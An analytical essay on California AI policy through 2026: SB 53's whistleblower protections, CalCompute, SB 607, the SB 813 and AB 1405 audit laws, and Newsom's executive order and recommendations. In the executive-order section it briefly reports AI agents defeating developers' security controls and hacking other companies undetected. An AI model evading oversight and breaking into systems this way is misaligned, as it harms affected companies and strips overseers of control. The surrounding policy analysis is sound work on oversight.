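California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report illegal conduct. SB 53 keeps that law and adds a section for "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The table compares both protections with SB 1047, using the San Francisco Public Press's account of whom the vetoed bill would have protected.

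| | General law, kept by SB 53 | SB 53's new section | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees only | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members |
| What | A violation of law, now including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
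| To whom | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, court orders, and fines of up to $10,000 | A lawsuit, court orders that stay in force during an appeal, and attorney's fees | Temporary court orders |

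Under SB 53's new section, a worker who sues only has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Suppose an engineer at a large developer maintains the software that delivers a model to customers. She discovers that one version lets users bypass the safeguards that keep the model from helping with biological weapons. Her manager tells her to drop the matter, so she writes to the attorney general, and the company fires her.

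She has no safety duties, so she is probably not a covered employee, and SB 53 doesn't protect her for reporting the danger itself. Her case depends on whether she reasonably believed that the company had broken a law. If the company had promised in its safety plan to test every version of the product and had skipped this one, she could report a violation of SB 53, and the general law would protect her. The same would be true if the company had told the public that its safeguards worked in every version, knowing that they didn't. But if the plan didn't cover testing different versions and the company had made no false statement, she might have no violation to report.

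Most employees' protection therefore depends partly on how much their employer has promised, because a vague safety plan gives them fewer possible violations to report than a detailed one. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer however vague her company's plan was, because she could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The release itself might also have been illegal, since SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed such a risk.

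She would still have some options under SB 53, though none gives her much certainty before she decides whether to speak. She could tell a covered colleague, who could then report the danger. She could argue that her work did involve managing the risk of incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might read the definition broadly enough to include anyone responsible for information security. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that California courts also let employees sue over firings that violate public policy.

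### Is the definition too narrow?

Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, argues that the law leaves out many people who are well placed to notice a danger, including contractors, consultants and outside auditors. The Institute for Law & AI adds that AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior. The threshold for harm also limits reporting, because a covered employee who expects an accident to kill 49 people has no clear right to report it as a catastrophic risk. Reliable estimates of deaths are rarely available for new technical risks.

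Some criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press's comparison table lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, but it protects covered employees who report a danger in advance and any employee who reports a violation that has hurt nobody. The confusion may come from the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm. The whistleblower section uses that list to help define which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would have to prove that the predicted damage would happen, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. That standard may still not reassure someone who would be risking a career on a prediction.

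Wiener defended the section as a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The San Francisco Public Press replied that whistleblower laws for aviation, railroads and cars already protect such reports, including those from contractors. Both points are fair, since the protection was new to California's general employment law but not to safety regulation.

The better defense of SB 53 is that it created new duties and made it possible to report breaches of them. Before 2026, an employee who saw a company ignore its published safety plan often had no violation to report, a gap the working group had identified. Now any employee of a large developer can report it. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers who aren't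 accused in them. One flaw is that employees may use the channel in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, so someone whose honest worry proved poorly grounded could lose that protection if the company worked out who had written the report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrow definition. He thought that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly, and he took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and being dragged into public disputes. His argument would be stronger if the law protected leaks to the press. But it protects reports to the government or inside the company, and an engineer who writes to the attorney general exposes few trade secrets, whatever her job title. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from the public records law.

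CalChamber and its allies, by contrast, objected that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. Vague wording is a problem, but it may hurt employees more than companies, because before making a report, an employee has to guess what a court will decide.

Even a legally protected whistleblower report may not lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

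## CalCompute, SB 607 and outside audits, to December 2026

SB 53 also addresses who can afford to do AI research, because it kept SB 1047's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. After the veto of SB 1047, an op-ed in CalMatters (2025) had argued that the idea still deserved attention.

Marketplace (2025) reported that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI had spent billions of dollars on hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. University researchers were the first to explore many of the ideas behind generative AI, but recent progress has come from making models bigger, and only a handful of companies can now afford to build and study the most advanced ones. CalCompute would give startups and nonprofit researchers access to a computing cluster. New York and the federal government have similar pilot programs.

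### What SB 53 says about CalCompute

SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium within California's Government Operations Agency to plan the CalCompute cluster, but it does not order anyone to build it. The consortium would submit its plan to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The agency's secretary would appoint eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The law reserves no seat for startups, although a technical expert could come from one.

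The consortium would have to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible," and the university could accept private donations for it. The law also calls for a "fully owned and hosted" platform, with staff to run it and train its users. Buying researchers time on Amazon's or Google's servers therefore probably wouldn't meet the requirement. The plan could include partnerships with technology companies if it showed that they were compatible with these conditions.

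The plan would also have to estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, suggest funding sources, and propose how to choose which users and projects to support. The consortium would dissolve when it submitted the plan, and the legislature would then have to decide whether to build the cluster.

The CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them. This applies to planning as well as construction, so without an appropriation there is no consortium and the January deadline does not apply.

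### Whether the work has started

The money for CalCompute had apparently not arrived by May 2026. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*, the consortium could not form without an appropriation, and the coalition was still lobbying for one. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget provided it. In August, the State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no CalCompute plan. The plan wasn't due for months, so its absence isn't evidence of a delay, but a consortium that didn't exist in May would have had little time to write one.

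The coalition consists of University of California students, alumni and faculty, and its partners include Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53. It has started writing its own report and, under the name CalCompute, asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for about $13,700 to pay for AI tools and rented computing. It told them it was writing the report SB 53 calls for and had a "mandate" to do so. SB 53, however, gives that task to the appointed consortium, and the coalition says on its website that it operates independently of the state government. Its research might help legislators, but submitting its report wouldn't satisfy the law.

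### How much a public cluster would help

*What Is CalCompute*, by the UC CalCompute Coalition, argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, and that training a single leading model can cost $80 million to $100 million. Universities can't compete with the largest developers at that cost, and a public cluster could do little to change that, because training even one such model on CalCompute would use up a comparable amount of publicly funded computing.

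California's campuses already share a smaller system, CENIC AIR, which had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026 (San Diego Supercomputer Center [SDSC], 2026). If each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second, which is probably generous, the system would need about three years at full speed to reach the threshold for a frontier model. A company with 100,000 such GPUs would need less than two weeks.

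Most academic work doesn't require training a frontier model, however. The coalition expects researchers to use public computing to repeat published experiments and to test whether open models resist misuse. These projects need far fewer chips, and a moderately sized cluster could support many of them. The cluster would be much less useful for studying closed models, because their developers keep the weights and decide what outsiders may examine. Nonnecke's 2023 complaint that researchers were losing access was about prices and query limits on companies' own systems, which a public cluster wouldn't remove.

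Universities are setting up their own AI computing facilities without waiting for the state. Echelman (2026), in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reported that some colleges were also designing AI products to rival ChatGPT. The University of California and the community colleges were discussing expanding these efforts while continuing to work with commercial providers. In CENIC AIR, colleges own their equipment, while SDSC and its partner CENIC handle the operations that require the most expertise. If that arrangement keeps growing, campus researchers will have less need for a separate state cluster. Startups and researchers outside the universities might still need one, so the rules about who could use CalCompute matter as much as its size.

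### SB 607 and Crittenden's remarks

Wiener's SB 607 also concerned research at the University of California. Wiener introduced it in September 2025 as a $23 billion bond measure to support research in California during federal funding cuts, according to *Senate Bill 607 aims to authorize AI as research concentration* (Saklawi, 2026). By January 8, 2026, the university had more than $230 million in terminated or suspended grants. Wiener had by then replaced the entire contents of SB 607, and he reintroduced the bond measure as SB 895.

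The new version would allow one of the four California Institutes for Science and Innovation, which include CITRIS, to add AI as an area of concentration. The director of another of the four, the California NanoSystems Institute, expected AI to go to an institute whose focus directly aligned with it. That would make CITRIS, whose subject is information technology, an obvious candidate.

Crittenden told Saklawi that the bill continued Wiener's interest in promoting AI's benefits while putting "guardrails around its use," and she linked it to SB 53. The bill fits the first aim well, but its connection to guardrails is less clear, because recognizing a research area puts no duty on any company. It could still contribute to guardrails if legislators use the research to write better rules. Crittenden said the institutes' work on AI includes policy research on worker surveillance, deepfakes and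 the manipulation of public opinion.

Her comment describes Wiener's motives and does not endorse SB 53. She did welcome the change to SB 607, saying "it will highlight the work that we are already doing." CITRIS's *Crittenden comments on state AI research bill* identifies her as its executive director and doesn't mention the Lab, so the remark is best read as her view as head of the institute the bill concerned. CITRIS had an interest in the outcome, since official recognition could help it ask for public money later.

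The bill might have had little practical effect. According to Crittenden, AI was already part of the work of all four institutes, although their founding legislation didn't mention it. Henry Friedman, a vice chair at UCLA's business school, thought the bill left "a lot of open space" about what it would do.

The Senate passed SB 607 unanimously on January 20. In late February the Assembly still had not sent it to a committee, and what happened to it after that is unclear. The legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, so the bill would have to be reintroduced if the Assembly had not passed it by then.

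In July, Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom’s final budget sends more than a billion dollars* reported that a $12 billion bond for science grants, also proposed by Wiener, "appears to be dead for now." The bond was probably a smaller version of the original $23 billion measure. The University of California and its graduate student workers' union had campaigned for it.

### Two audit laws that don't require audits

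SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it doesn't require developers to hire any. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who might do these evaluations.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations," which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for choosing them by January 1, 2028. It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An assessor can charge a developer market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. This partly addresses the worry about auditors under SB 1047, whom developers would also have chosen and paid. An assessor could still assess a client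 leniently in the hope of being hired again.

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an assessor or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

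SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit to strengthen its defense. But the law leaves the choice to developers, and a developer has less reason to invite an assessor in if it has more to hide.

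AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to be audited. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. An auditor can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept work where a financial or personal interest would compromise its independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

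The governor's office called these laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to adopt such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. It also describes a separate California law, SB 1119, that does require independent audits. That law covers child safety at companies that operate companion chatbots, which could include a frontier developer, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

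### The September executive order

On September 18, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). It brought forward the deadline for SB 813's criteria by eight months, to May 2027, and the deadline for the auditor registry by 13 months, to December 2027. It also asked the Government Operations Agency to study possible requirements, including assessors stationed in large developers' laboratories, independent verification of safety plans and risk assessments, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order does not itself require any company to undergo an audit.

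Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The kill switch and the outside checks resemble requirements in that bill, but assessors working inside a laboratory could see more than an annual auditor who reads the developer's records.

Newsom was responding to reports that AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These incidents are an early test of SB 53's reporting rules. In his order, Newsom asked for a broader definition of a critical safety incident that would cover the incidents developers had recently reported, which suggests that the rules are too narrow. Under the current definition, a developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's database if nobody is hurt.

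### Evidence on how SB 53 is working

Official evidence is still scarce. The state's first annual summaries of incident reports and of whistleblower reports to the attorney general are not due until January 2027.

The most detailed outside study is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others. They see SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. The law is supposed to produce evidence for later rules by letting companies design their own safeguards and giving government ways to verify what the companies report. They call it a critical first step that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They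 also consider some basic questions unsettled, including how detailed safety plans should be and which companies the rules should cover.

Singer is partly assessing his own idea, since he helped write the working group report that first set out this approach. One of his co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model, and their call for stronger verification is more persuasive because it points out this weakness in a policy they favor.

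### The November recommendations

Eight days after the Carnegie report, the state published the recommendations Newsom had requested. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) had named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, who studies how to design AI regulation, and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

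Of these measures, only the recommendations would require frontier developers to undergo outside safety checks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

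This goes further than SB 1047 and comes close to the mandatory standards that Nonnecke and her co-authors proposed in 2023. Newsom now complains that Washington leaves regulation "up to the companies themselves." WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September to endorse that approach.

The recommendations are not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to make them requirements.
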